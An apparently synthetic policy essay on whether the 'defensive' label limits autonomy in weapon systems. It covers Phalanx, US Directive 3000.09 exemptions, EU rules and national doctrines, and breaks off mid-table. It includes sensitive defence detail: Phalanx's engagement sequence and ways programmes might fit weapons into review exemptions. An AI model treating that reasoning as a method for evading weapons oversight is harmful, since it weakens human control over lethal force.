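# Does the Defensive Label Constrain Autonomy in Deployed Weapon Systems?

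## What does it mean to call a weapon defensive?

Several types of weapon now in service can find a target and fire at it without a person approving the shot. States and manufacturers call many of them defensive: ship guns that shoot down missiles, armed sensor posts on borders, weapons for destroying small drones, and sometimes armed drones that circle over an area until a target appears. A defensive label is any such classification by a state or manufacturer in law, policy, procurement or diplomacy. People often treat the label as a reason to worry less about the weapon. Whether it also limits what the weapon does is a separate question, which is hard to answer because "defensive" has several meanings.

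### A gun on a destroyer

According to CENTCOM (2024), the US military command for the Middle East, the destroyer USS Gravely shot down an anti-ship cruise missile that Houthi forces in Yemen fired toward the Red Sea late on 30 January 2024. CENTCOM did not name the weapon used, but according to a senior defence official in Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024), it was the ship's Phalanx. This 20-millimetre cannon fires up to 4,500 rounds a minute and is the last layer of a warship's defences, behind longer-range missiles and guns. Tollast (2024), in *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact*, put the interception about 1.6 kilometres from the ship and the speed of Houthi cruise missiles at around 1,100 kilometres an hour. At that speed, the missile would have reached the ship in roughly five seconds.

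These accounts do not specify whether a sailor ordered the burst or the gun fired by itself. Phalanx can work either way. According to the U.S. Navy's fact file *MK 15* (2021), the gun can search for, detect, evaluate, track and engage targets unaided, then assess whether it has destroyed them. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the US policy on autonomous weapons, writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that a human normally controls the gun directly and switches it to automatic mode when more threats are coming in than a person can track and engage. The gun then fires at whatever meets its conditions, without anyone pressing a button for each shot.

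The U.S. Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Phalanx meets this definition in automatic mode. The definition has spread well beyond the United States, and it doesn't require artificial intelligence or even a computer.

An operator can control a weapon's engagements through approval or supervision. Under operator approval, the weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected; the U.S. Department of Defense calls such a weapon semi-autonomous. The operator may select a group of targets, but it must be a particular group, such as one formation of tanks, and not "any tank of this model." Under operator supervision, the weapon selects its own targets while an operator watches and can stop an engagement. If the operator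 does nothing, a weapon that needs approval holds its fire, while a supervised weapon shoots. When a missile is five seconds away, a supervisor may have too little time to intervene.

A weapon's abilities can also differ from its permitted use. Anduril, an American arms company, makes a drone called the Altius that can carry out a whole mission by itself, from search to strike. Yet according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still make the final decision on each target. The company had marketed the drone as merely supervised. So the same machine could count as autonomous, supervised or semi-autonomous, depending on how its users run it.

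An autonomous weapon compares sensor readings with a target profile, the set of readings it treats as a target, rather than recognising "an enemy missile" as a sailor does. *Target profiles* (2020), by Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns for scrutiny of weapons, explains this with landmines. A typical anti-personnel mine explodes when something heavier than about 10 kilograms compresses a spring. Its designers intended it to hit soldiers, but its profile includes anything above that weight, including children. An anti-vehicle mine with a threshold of 150 kilograms has a narrower profile, though a tractor would still set it off. Other weapons use the heat-shape of an armoured vehicle, the sound of a ship or, for some counter-missile systems, a radar signature. In each case the profile and the intended targets overlap only partly, and the person who activates the weapon has to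 know what else fits the profile.

### Function, posture and legal ground

"Defensive" can describe a weapon's function (stopping an attack that is already under way), its posture (protecting territory or forces instead of seizing or striking somebody else's), or the legal ground for firing it (self-defence). Often all three descriptions are true at once, which makes it easy to argue for one and assume the others. But in quite ordinary cases, some are true and others aren't.

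Bahtic (2026) reported in *US Navy destroyer downs 12 drones, 4 missiles in Middle East* that the destroyer USS Spruance shot down 12 drones and four anti-ship cruise missiles on a single deployment. Each of those shots was defensive in function. On the same deployment, the ship launched dozens of Tomahawk cruise missiles at Iranian military targets and disabled a cargo vessel while enforcing a naval blockade. Its posture was not defensive in any ordinary sense, and its air defences helped it stay within reach of Iran and keep striking.

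A sentry gun on a border has the opposite combination. Its posture is defensive because it stays on its own side and guards what is behind it, but its function may not be defensive. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) describes a South Korean model, the Samsung SGR-1, that finds its targets with motion detectors. Someone walking toward a fence is not necessarily attacking. They might be an infiltrator, a defector or a lost farmer, and shooting the farmer would not stop an attack.

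The legal meaning is the hardest to pin down. In December 2023 the destroyer USS Mason shot down an attack drone that was heading toward it. Officials called this self-defence, but Correll (2023), in *USS Mason takes down drone for at least the second time*, reported that they were not sure the ship was the target. A captain can't wait for certainty, so the claim of self-defence came before anyone had established that the ship was under attack. A weapon can also perform a defensive function without any right of self-defence, as it would if a navy that had started an illegal war shot down the missiles its victim fired back.

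Self-defence bears on whether a state may use force at all, but the law on how it fights is the same for attackers and defenders. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions counts any violence against an opponent as an attack, "whether in offence or in defence". *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, concludes that every strike by an autonomous weapon must comply with the rules on attacks. Calling a weapon defensive therefore doesn't release a state from its duty to spare civilians.

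All three meanings concern how or why someone uses a weapon, but people usually apply the label to the weapon itself. This makes some sense, because a short-range gun built around an anti-missile radar is poorly suited to an invasion. But the label matches a weapon's use or purpose only loosely, and the match weakens as the weapon gains range, mobility or new kinds of target.

### Four families of weapon

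Point defence is short-range protection of one ship, vehicle or site against incoming missiles, shells or aircraft. The best-known example is Phalanx, in service since 1980. *Last line of defense*, a page by its manufacturer, RTX, describes a land version that the US Army uses against rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. Armoured vehicles carry smaller systems that destroy incoming projectiles. The functional meaning of "defensive" fits point defence better than any other family of weapons, and the ICRC (2016) treated "anti-material defensive weapons" as one broad group of existing autonomous weapons. The targets still vary, since the current version of Phalanx can also engage helicopters and small fast boats. Those are materiel targets (equipment rather than persons), but they generally have people inside.

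Border sentries are fixed or mobile armed sensor posts that guard a boundary or perimeter. They can be autonomous in some functions but not others. Firlej and Taeihagh divide a weapon into four functions: trigger, targeting, navigation and mobility. On their account, the SGR-1 is autonomous only in targeting. It finds the person by itself, but a human has to fire.

Loitering munitions are single-use armed drones that wait over an area and then dive on a target. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, could already detect and destroy radar emitters without an operator choosing them. The ICRC gives loitering munitions as its example of "offensive" autonomous weapons, and puts the word in quotation marks itself. A state that calls one defensive usually has to mean its military posture or its legal grounds for using force, because a munition that searches for a radar or a tank usually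 isn't stopping an attack already in progress.

Counter-drone weapons are guns, interceptors, jammers and lasers for stopping small drones. They overlap heavily with point defence. *Navy Destroyer Packs New 'Piggy-Backed' Point Defense System* (Trevithick, 2026) describes a mount on an American destroyer that combines a 30-millimetre cannon with a heavy machine gun, and calls it an important improvement, especially against drones. Militaries want such weapons quickly. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, reissued a memo meant to reform the Pentagon's slow approvals for buying and fielding them.

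### How to tell whether the label constrains

The defensive label constrains a weapon system if, without the label, the system would have had more autonomy, had more kinds of target, or been used in ways more likely to widen or intensify a conflict. This is hard to test because we can't observe what would have happened without the label. Finding a weapon with a defensive label and limited autonomy, targets, and use isn't enough, since something other than the label may have limited them.

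The defensive label could also loosen control. Horowitz notes that US policy exempts Phalanx from the extra senior review that some autonomous weapons need, on the ground that it is "purely defensive". By itself, the exemption removes a check, but it could still constrain weapons programmes indirectly if it came with conditions and they kept within them to avoid the review. Judging whether an exemption constrains programmes therefore requires examining its conditions and how programmes responded to them.

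There are at least five rival explanations for whatever restraint turns up.

Reaction time is the most obvious factor besides the label that could affect how much autonomy a weapon has. A crew with a missile five seconds away has a strong reason to want an automatic mode, while an operator watching a person cross a field on foot has time to look, think and call a superior. The ship gun and the border gun are both labelled defensive, but if the ship gun fires by itself and the border gun waits for a human, the speed of their targets could account for the whole difference.

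A weapon's target list may be short simply because its sensors can tell only a few kinds of object apart. Horowitz's rule of thumb is that the "cleaner" the battlefield, the easier it is to see how an autonomous weapon could work well. It is easier to show that software can identify ships or aircraft than that it can judge whether a person is a combatant. Very few other things, for example, look like a fast object skimming toward a ship over open water.

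*Swords and Shields*, an article from Georgetown University, argues that defensive autonomous weapons are likely to be cheaper than offensive ones because they don't need to move. If it is right, some guns stay behind the border because a turret on a post costs less than a vehicle that can fight its way forward, and their owners' peaceful intentions have little to do with it.

The laws of war encourage narrow targeting regardless of a weapon's label. The ICRC argues that commanders must judge the lawfulness of every possible strike before they activate an autonomous weapon. They can do that only for targets whose legal status is unlikely to change before the strike. A missile or a warship is a military objective by nature, not merely through its current use or location, so it will still be one in an hour. A soldier may surrender or be wounded in that time, after which attacking him is unlawful.

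Domestic politics is harder to assess, but it can limit autonomy in weapons even where no rule does. Horowitz writes that many people inside the Pentagon believed autonomous weapons were prohibited, and that senior leaders sometimes cited a "human in the loop" requirement that US policy doesn't contain. An official who believes this, or fears a dispute with colleagues who do, may well keep a human in control of firing for reasons unrelated to the defensive label.

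To separate the label from these rivals, the record has to contain something that the rivals don't predict equally well. Reasons are scarcer than technical facts, partly because, as Firlej and Taeihagh point out, some military rules, including rules of engagement, are classified. Four kinds of evidence would help:

- A design refused. A ministry or a buyer turns down a system or a feature because it would no longer count as defensive. The stated reason is essential here, since buyers also refuse things for being expensive or unreliable.
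- A mode disabled. The weapon can fire unaided and its users have switched that ability off. The Altius shows that this kind of restraint exists, but nothing in the account of it connects the restraint to a defensive label.
- A target class excluded. The U.S. Department of Defense, in the 2012 version of its directive, allowed supervised autonomous weapons for local defence "with the exception of selecting humans as targets". That ties a limit on targets directly to a defensive role, and it's a promising piece of evidence. The laws of war and domestic politics would both predict the same exclusion, though.
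- Similar technology treated differently under another label. This is the most useful kind, because sensors, speed and cost stay roughly the same while the label changes. The direction of the difference matters: if the weapon called offensive gets a human on the trigger and its defensive twin doesn't, then the label has an effect, and the effect is to permit more autonomy. An organisation chart won't settle it. The Pentagon created a single manager for "unmanned offensive and defensive systems" in 2026, as Williams (2026), in *Under new management*, reported, but two weapons can share a manager and still face different rules.

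## What do national and EU rules permit when a system counts as defensive?

The United States has unusually detailed public rules on how a weapon's defensive role affects the scrutiny it gets. A weapon that can fire without human approval may skip an extra round of high-level review if it defends certain things, shoots at equipment and has an operator who can stop it. In the EU, a defensive purpose helps protect a project's access to research money. Most other governments use "defensive" to describe their armed forces or national strategy, which has little bearing on how much any particular weapon does by itself.

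### Who approves an American autonomous weapon

The American rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), an internal policy that bans no type of weapon. Horowitz told reporters in January 2023 that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, still corrects news reports that US policy forbids lethal autonomous weapons.

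Some duties apply to every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon that the directive covers, whatever its role. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapon must pass realistic tests, and lawyers must review it. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that a weapon can meet the human judgment requirement without a human in the loop to approve each shot. On that reading, a captain who decides when to switch a ship gun to automatic may be exercising enough judgment, even though the gun then selects which missile to shoot at. The directive excludes mines, so these rules don't apply to a minefield that protects a border, whether or not it is labelled defensive.

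Unless an exemption covers its intended use, a weapon also needs senior review if it is autonomous or has both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes. This includes older weapons modified to operate autonomously. An approved weapon needs another review if changes to its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets take it outside what officials approved.

The review happens twice. The first is before formal development, when a programme moves from maturing its technology to engineering a product. The Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest officer in the US military, must all approve the weapon. The second is before fielding, when the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Fielding means any operational use, so a service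 that sends a weapon to war can't avoid the review by calling it a prototype.

At the development stage, these officials check that the weapon will finish its engagements within the time and area its commander intended and, if it can't, will stop or refer back to its operator. They also check that the design and planned use account for risks to non-targets, and that there is a test plan and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they want test results, a full legal review, trained operators, and proof that engineers can quickly reprogram a weapon that doesn't work as intended.

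An exempt weapon still goes through ordinary purchasing, testing and legal review. It skips two reviews in which three of the Pentagon's most senior officials would put the same questions to its developers. This spares a programme manager real work, though less than the word "exemption" might suggest.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review for weapons that aren't exempt, if the vice chairman or any of the three under secretaries requests it in cases of urgent military need. Under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the deputy could not waive the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause has no such exception, but a separate paragraph that the waiver doesn't cover still requires the services to carry out legal reviews. The U.S. Congress has since required the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any waiver, with the reasons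 for it, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected duration.

### How the exemptions changed between 2012 and 2023

The directive has no category called "defensive weapons". Its exemptions depend on how the military intends to use a weapon, and some of them have nothing to do with defence. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt because an operator has already chosen the target. So are autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, such as some jammers. The other exemptions are for defence, and the Pentagon rewrote them substantially in 2023. (The Department of Defense also amended the 2012 directive in 2017, but only to update titles and references.)

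| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision of defensive weapons | "Human-supervised" | "Operator-supervised" |
| Targets of defensive weapons | Any, "with the exception of selecting humans as targets" | "Materiel targets" |
| Defence of bases | "Static defense of manned installations" | Static defence of "installations with personnel", including by a weapon located elsewhere |
| Defence of crewed ships, aircraft and vehicles | "Onboard defense of manned platforms" | "Onboard and/or networked defense" of platforms with people aboard |
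| Type of attack on a base or crewed platform | "Time-critical or saturation" | The same |
| Defence of drones and robotic vehicles or vessels | No exemption | Exempt if the drone or vehicle is "operationally deployed"; any type of attack |
| Semi-autonomous weapons | Exempt, but one on an uncrewed platform must not pick new targets if it loses communications | Exempt if the weapon has no mode intended to be autonomous |
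| Non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment | Exempt | Exempt |

A saturation attack is one with too many incoming weapons for the defenders to handle one by one. The directive does not define "time-critical", "saturation", "static" or "local defense", the phrase that covers both bases and crewed platforms. Much therefore depends on how the armed services interpret these terms.

The exemption used to cover any target except people and now covers only equipment. Although that category is narrower, the new wording makes it easier to exempt a gun that automatically fires at crewed speedboats. Under the old wording, one could argue that such a gun was selecting the people aboard as targets. That argument is now much harder to make, because a speedboat is equipment even with a crew aboard. Under both versions, autonomous weapons that target people as such are not exempt, but they are allowed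 if they pass senior review.

In 2012, an exempt gun had to be on the ship it was defending. Since 2023, an exempt weapon in a networked defence can be on another ship, or in a battery some distance from the base it protects, as long as the defence still counts as "local". This makes engineering sense because a sensor on one ship may detect a missile that another ship is better placed to hit. But it also means nobody can tell from a weapon's location whether it is exempt.

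The exemption for defending drones and robots is new, and in one respect it is looser than the one for defending sailors and soldiers. A supervised weapon that protects a crewed ship is exempt only when it intercepts time-critical or saturation attacks. For a weapon that protects a robotic boat, the directive contains neither that condition nor the word "local". It also doesn't restrict where the boat is or what it is doing. Machines are presumably easier to send into dangerous places than people are, so this exemption could matter most in enemy-controlled areas.

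Dropping the old rule about lost communications probably matters less. A drone that starts choosing its own targets when its radio link fails has an autonomous mode, and under the 2023 text that alone disqualifies it from the semi-autonomous exemption.

Two other provisions limit the exemptions. Regional commanders must make sure that nobody uses or modifies an exempt weapon in a way that falls outside its exemption, unless senior officials specifically approve. The 2012 directive already contained that duty, and the Department of Defense kept it in 2023. The newer directive also calls for purchasing rules that require a programme to document its claim to an exemption, once before formal development and again before fielding. A programme that calls its gun defensive therefore commits to supervision and to equipment as the target, and needs a review to go beyond those limits. This is the best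 evidence so far that a defensive classification can constrain a weapon. But the constraint comes from the conditions attached to the exemption, and the paragraph that sets those conditions also waives the review for weapons that meet them.

### Four weapons under the 2023 rules

The directive includes a flow chart for working out whether a weapon needs senior review. A programme can go ahead without one if any of the following is true:

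- An earlier senior review already covers the weapon, or the military intends to use it only as a semi-autonomous weapon.
- It is a supervised weapon that targets materiel in order to defend bases or crewed platforms from time-critical or saturation attacks.
- It is a supervised weapon that targets materiel in order to defend drones or robotic vehicles.
- It applies only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel.

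In automatic mode, a ship gun like Phalanx selects its own targets, so it isn't semi-autonomous. It still needs no senior review when it fires at an incoming missile, because sailors can stop it, the missile is equipment, the attack is time-critical and there are people aboard the ship. The same is true if it fires at a small crewed boat rushing the ship. It would need review if the navy gave it a target profile for swimmers, or wanted to use automatic fire to clear a coastline ahead of a landing.

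The supervision in this example is weaker than the term suggests. A weapon counts as operator-supervised if its design lets operators "intervene and terminate engagements" before the damage becomes unacceptable. The directive sets no minimum time to intervene, so a stop button can satisfy the definition even if the crew has no time to press it. The button would be more useful for stopping a gun that had begun to fire at the wrong aircraft and was about to do so again.

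Suppose an armed ground robot carries a gun that automatically fires on whatever attacks it. The exemption for defending robotic vehicles covers the gun if it targets incoming drones and rockets and a distant operator can switch it off. The exemption also seems to cover automatic fire at a truck with a machine gun on the back, although that would probably kill the driver. It doesn't cover automatic fire at a soldier running up with an explosive charge. If the radio link fails and the gun keeps firing, the robot no longer has the supervision that the exemption requires.

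This robot could also take part in an assault. If an operator chose each target for its main weapon, that weapon would be semi-autonomous, while the defensive gun operated autonomously. Each function would then fit an exemption, and the robot as a whole would appear to need no senior review. Although the robot would be attacking, its autonomy would be used for defense, and only the autonomy matters under the directive.

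The rules treat a radar-hunting loitering munition more strictly, at least at first. According to Just Security, Israel's Harpy arguably meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. It isn't semi-autonomous, because "any enemy radar" is a class of target and not a particular group. The non-lethal exemption doesn't apply because the Harpy carries explosives, and the exemption for intercepting attacks on bases or ships doesn't cover striking a radar. The Harpy therefore needs senior review, even if the air force that wants it says it protects pilots.

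Its makers might avoid that result in two ways. First, an operator could pick one known radar and launch the munition so that this radar is very probably the only one within its seeker's view. The directive counts homing weapons that work like this as semi-autonomous, even when they lock on after launch. The second, less obvious way is to use the exemption for defending drones. A supervised munition could fly ahead of a group of drones and destroy any radar that could guide missiles toward them. It would be striking materiel to defend deployed drones, and this exemption doesn't require it to intercept anything. The wording leaves room for this argument, though it is unclear whether the Pentagon would accept it.

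The last case is a counter-drone turret. Hegseth ordered the military to pursue this type of weapon faster in October 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*). The turret is exempt if it has a supervisor and is defending a staffed airbase against an incoming swarm. It isn't exempt at a fuel depot if the depot has no personnel. If the military replaces the gun with a jammer, the weapon is exempt at the depot too, even without a supervisor. A laser that burns through drones is harder to classify, because the directive doesn't define "non-kinetic".

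Across the four cases, the outcome depends much more on the target and what the weapon protects than on whether people would ordinarily call the weapon defensive. The turret guarding a fuel depot needs senior review even though it is clearly defensive, while the self-protecting robot in an assault probably doesn't.

### How many weapons have needed the review?

In March 2019, more than six years after the policy began, the Pentagon said that no weapon had yet needed senior review. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) cites that statement and reports that officials later stopped giving such answers. In August 2023, a senior Pentagon expert said "we have started" the review process but that the details were classified. A spokesperson then declined to comment on any particular weapon or to explain why officials had stopped answering.

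The United States had autonomous weapons despite the zero. The same article quotes Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defence secretary, on the military's decades of work with such systems, from Aegis destroyers to the ship and land versions of Phalanx, none of which needed the review.

The figure may mean that the exemptions were so wide that they covered everything the military wanted. Programme managers may instead have kept their weapons within the exemptions to avoid three very senior reviewers, in which case the conditions were working. Horowitz's recollection that many officials wrongly thought autonomous weapons were forbidden suggests that some ideas were never proposed. The technology for anything more ambitious may also not have been ready by 2019. The count isn't enough to distinguish these explanations. That would require the record of a programme whose managers wanted to go further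 but changed the design because of the review.

The U.S. Congress requires an annual report listing every lethal autonomous weapon that senior officials have approved under the directive, every one that has received a waiver, and every one under review. The first report was due by 31 December 2025, according to DefenseScoop (2024), and the requirement runs until the end of 2029. But the reports go to the congressional defence committees, and the last public official count appears to be the zero from 2019. In July 2026, Just Security found no reports that the US military had authorised a fully autonomous offensive weapon, but also no direct Pentagon statement ruling it out. It named one project that might eventually produce such a weapon, Whiplash, which aims to build autonomous armed jet skis.

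### Arguments over the policy, and the 2026 order to rewrite it

Human Rights Watch, which has campaigned since 2012 for a treaty against weapons without meaningful human control, reviewed the Pentagon's directive in 2013. It described the policy as in effect a moratorium on lethal autonomous weapons and objected that senior officials could waive it. The description was too generous, since the directive allowed these weapons with three officials' approval. The objection has held up better, because the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive at any time, and in 2023 it did so and widened the defensive exemptions.

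Horowitz called the 2023 revision "not a major policy change", in remarks that Breaking Defense reported. He has a point about the main structure, since the general duties, the two stages of approval and the list of things that reviewers check all carried over, and several of the requirements became more specific. The defence of the policy is that it makes autonomous weapons reliable and lawful without trying to guess which ones the military will need. A ship's anti-missile gun has decades of use behind it, so there is little reason for the vice chairman to review each new variant. This argument is persuasive for the gun but less so for the robot-defence exemption, which had no comparable record and came with fewer conditions.

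Officials haven't always described the policy accurately. In June 2026 a Pentagon official told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop". The exemption for supervised weapons would make no sense if the directive required an operator in the loop.

That statement came during an argument over rewriting the directive again. On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year afterwards. The stated aims include adopting AI faster, removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and keeping systems reliable and controllable. The memorandum doesn't mention defensive weapons or the exemptions.

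Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth that a rapid update could put American troops, allies and partners at risk. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce that risk if the new version sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited the human judgment of commanders and operators. Horowitz was calmer, telling NOTUS that the military has its own reasons to want reliable weapons and that Congress could use the occasion to put human decisions about force into law. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator from South Dakota, thought any policy on the subject might be out of date in six months.

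Others wanted the update to do more than revise procedures. Just Security asked for clearer definitions, giving the example of a drone swarm sent against a single tank formation. If the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives, it isn't obvious whether the swarm may hunt them one by one and still count as semi-autonomous. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, proposed treating target-selection software as part of the weapon. The House Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would also extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The Senate committee's version stressed human judgment while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons, according to Liang (2026) in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

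A defensive exception is easy to justify in new rules. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, recommended that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before any autonomous lethal engagement, with categorical exclusions for time-critical defence. Without such an exclusion, the mandatory wait would have let the missile hit USS Gravely, whose crew had roughly five seconds in total to respond. But the exclusion also creates an incentive to have weapons classified as time-critical defence.

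The 90 days ran out on 3 September 2026, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon issued the update. If it did, a 2023 law gave it 30 days to notify the defence committees and explain the changes, according to the Congressional Research Service. It could have notified them without publishing the update, so the absence of public news doesn't show that the Pentagon failed to issue it. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has moved ahead with an Autonomous Warfare Command, which may use these weapons. By 2 December, two months after Hegseth proposed the command, an internal memo had set near-term deadlines for it, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

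The outcome matters for the defensive label even if the Pentagon leaves the exemptions unchanged. If a new directive made senior review quick or optional, programmes would have little reason to keep their weapons supervised and aimed at equipment just to avoid that review, and the label would stop constraining them.

### Defensive purposes in EU rules

The EU has no counterpart to the American directive, because its member states decide what their own forces may field. The EU's AI Act doesn't cover such weapons either, since it excludes AI that is exclusively for military purposes, whether offensive or defensive. But the EU does pay for weapons research through the European Defence Fund, and Article 10(6) of the 2021 regulation that set up the Fund contains a rule about autonomous weapons.

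Under that rule, the Fund can't support the development of lethal autonomous weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control over selection and engagement decisions" when they carry out strikes against humans. The same sentence still allows funding for "early warning systems and countermeasures for defensive purposes". The word "defensive" therefore has a binding legal effect here, but only on who may receive money. A member state remains free to build an ineligible weapon at its own expense.

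The effect of the defensive clause is unclear. The ban on funding concerns strikes against humans, so an automatic gun that shoots only at missiles would be eligible without the clause. A weapon that an operator can supervise may be eligible too, because the regulation requires only the "possibility" of meaningful control. The clause could make a difference for a countermeasure that kills people with no such possibility, such as an air defence system that fires by itself at crewed aircraft. The phrase "without prejudice" might protect funding for that system, or it might only reassure makers of missile defences that the ban does not cover their systems. The second reading seems more natural, but the wording permits either.

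The European Parliament had dealt with crewed aircraft more directly in its resolution of 12 September 2018 on autonomous weapon systems. The resolution called for work toward a binding ban on lethal autonomous weapons, but stated that systems designed to defend "own platforms, forces and populations against highly dynamic threats" such as missiles, munitions and aircraft "are not considered lethal autonomous weapon systems". The defensive label has its strongest effect here, since it removes a whole group of weapons from the category that Parliament wanted to ban. Members limited this exclusion in the same paragraph by stating that human operators should decide whether to engage "human-inhabited aircraft".

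The American directive doesn't limit its defensive exemption to targets without people aboard. A crewed helicopter counts as materiel, so a supervised ship gun that fires at one by itself can be exempt. The European Parliament's resolution would require a human decision to fire at the helicopter but allow automatic fire at an incoming missile, although the same gun may handle both. The resolution isn't binding, so no navy had to change its settings, but it shows that a state could base a defensive exception on whether the target has people aboard.

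### Seven other countries

The British Ministry of Defence has no formal exemption for defensive weapons. *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), its policy on military AI, rejected weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". What is appropriate depends on the situation, and the ministry gives the example of a ship whose defences may have to fire on incoming hypersonic missiles faster than a person could react. A defensive task can therefore justify more autonomy in Britain as well, but this depends on a judgment about the circumstances rather than a list of conditions like the American one.

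Germany's constitution provides for armed forces "for defence" and outlaws preparations for a war of aggression. Those provisions bind the government, but they concern the purpose of the forces, not how their weapons choose targets. The 2021 coalition agreement, a political programme rather than a law, rejected lethal autonomous weapons that are completely outside human control. It made no exception for defensive weapons and hardly needed one, because a gun that a crew can switch off isn't completely outside human control.

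In Japan, "defensive" has legal weight. Governments have long interpreted the constitution's renunciation of war as permitting only the minimum force necessary for self-defence. On that basis, Japanese defence white papers rule out intercontinental ballistic missiles, long-range strategic bombers and attack aircraft carriers. The defensive classification therefore keeps whole classes of weapon out of Japan's arsenal, something the American directive has never done. But the limit depends on range and destructive power, regardless of how much human control a weapon has, so it doesn't rule out a short-range gun that fires by itself. Japan has separately stated that it won't develop fully autonomous lethal weapons, whether or not they are defensive.

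South Korea's constitution renounces "aggressive wars" and gives the armed forces the mission of defending the country. Again, this restricts the purpose of a war. A border sentry gun complies whether a soldier fires it or it fires autonomously, so any limit on its autonomy has to come from another source.

The Israeli military's published doctrine describes the country as defensive on the strategic level, with no territorial ambitions, but it also favours carrying the fighting quickly into enemy territory. Because a defensive posture can accommodate both without contradiction, an engineer can't use it to determine whether a loitering munition needs an operator's approval.

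China's 2020 National Defence Law commits the country to a defence policy that is defensive in nature and to "active defence", a doctrine that includes striking back after an attack. The law sets no rules for autonomous weapons based on this commitment. When Chinese diplomats in Geneva described which autonomous weapons they would find unacceptable, they used characteristics such as whether the weapon can be switched off, not whether its role is defensive or offensive.

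Russia applies the label even more widely, describing its nuclear policy as defensive by nature in both the 2020 and 2024 versions of its official principles on nuclear deterrence. If the term can cover intercontinental missiles, it can also cover smaller weapons with any degree of autonomy.

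## How much do point-defence systems do on their own?

Since about 1980, some point-defence weapons have been able to carry out a whole engagement without a person. Engineers gave them this ability because missiles can arrive faster than a crew can deal with them. But crews don't always use it. In the best-documented cases, they left the automatic mode off for fear of hitting friendly aircraft. The defensive label explains little about how much these weapons do on their own, since it stays the same in every mode.

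### A Phalanx engagement from search to kill

In October 1967, Egyptian missile boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with Soviet-designed Styx missiles. Navies had prepared to shoot down crewed aircraft, and their ships had little defence against small, fast, low-flying missiles. According to NavWeaps, an online reference on naval weapons, the sinking caused a panic. The American company General Dynamics later turned an Army anti-aircraft gun into an automated naval one, which became Phalanx.

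Before an engagement, a sailor loads the gun, switches it on and selects automatic mode. The search radar turns 90 times a minute and detects a missile at about 10 nautical miles (18.5 kilometres). The computer starts tracking the missile and checks whether it is getting closer, whether it could manoeuvre to hit the ship given its heading and speed, and whether its speed is between a set minimum and maximum. The gun does not fire at an object that fails any of these checks. If the missile passes all three, the computer gives it a priority, and a second radar locks on at about 5 nautical miles.

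The gun opens fire at about 2 nautical miles. The tracking radar follows the missile and the outgoing bullets at the same time, and the computer adjusts the gun's aim to bring the bullets onto the missile. Engineers call this closed-loop spotting, and according to NavWeaps the third bullet is usually on target. The bullets contain no explosive, so they have to damage the missile's body enough for the rushing air to tear it apart, or set off its warhead. The computer counts the missile as destroyed if it disappears from the radar, or if it breaks up and abruptly changes speed and direction. Then the gun stops or moves on to the next threat. The system can process up to six threats at a time, but a full magazine of 1,550 rounds lasts only about 21 seconds at the highest rate of fire.

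People exert most of their control before an engagement begins. The operator chooses the mode and can change the speed limits, while software and mechanical stops keep the gun from firing into its own ship. During an engagement, the operator can override the gun and break off. Manual mode differs only in that a sailor has to fire the gun after the computer finds the threat and recommends firing. In both modes, the crew relies on the computer to work out what counts as a threat.

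The gun doesn't recognise the coded signals that friendly aircraft send to identify themselves. It picks out targets by their movement, so a friendly jet flying low toward the ship could fit its target profile. The current version's control stations let operators track and identify a target visually before the gun engages it, according to RTX, but a crew may not have time to do this.

### How much time a crew has

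Radar waves bend only slightly around the Earth, so a low-flying missile stays hidden until it comes over the horizon. The usual approximation for the distance to that horizon, in kilometres, is

4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂),

where h₁ is the height of the antenna and h₂ the height of the missile, both in metres. An antenna 20 metres above the water can see a missile flying at 5 metres from about 28 kilometres. The table gives the time until impact from that point and from each later stage of a Phalanx engagement. It covers a subsonic missile flying at 300 metres a second and a supersonic one at 900.

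| Distance of the missile | Time left at 300 m/s | Time left at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
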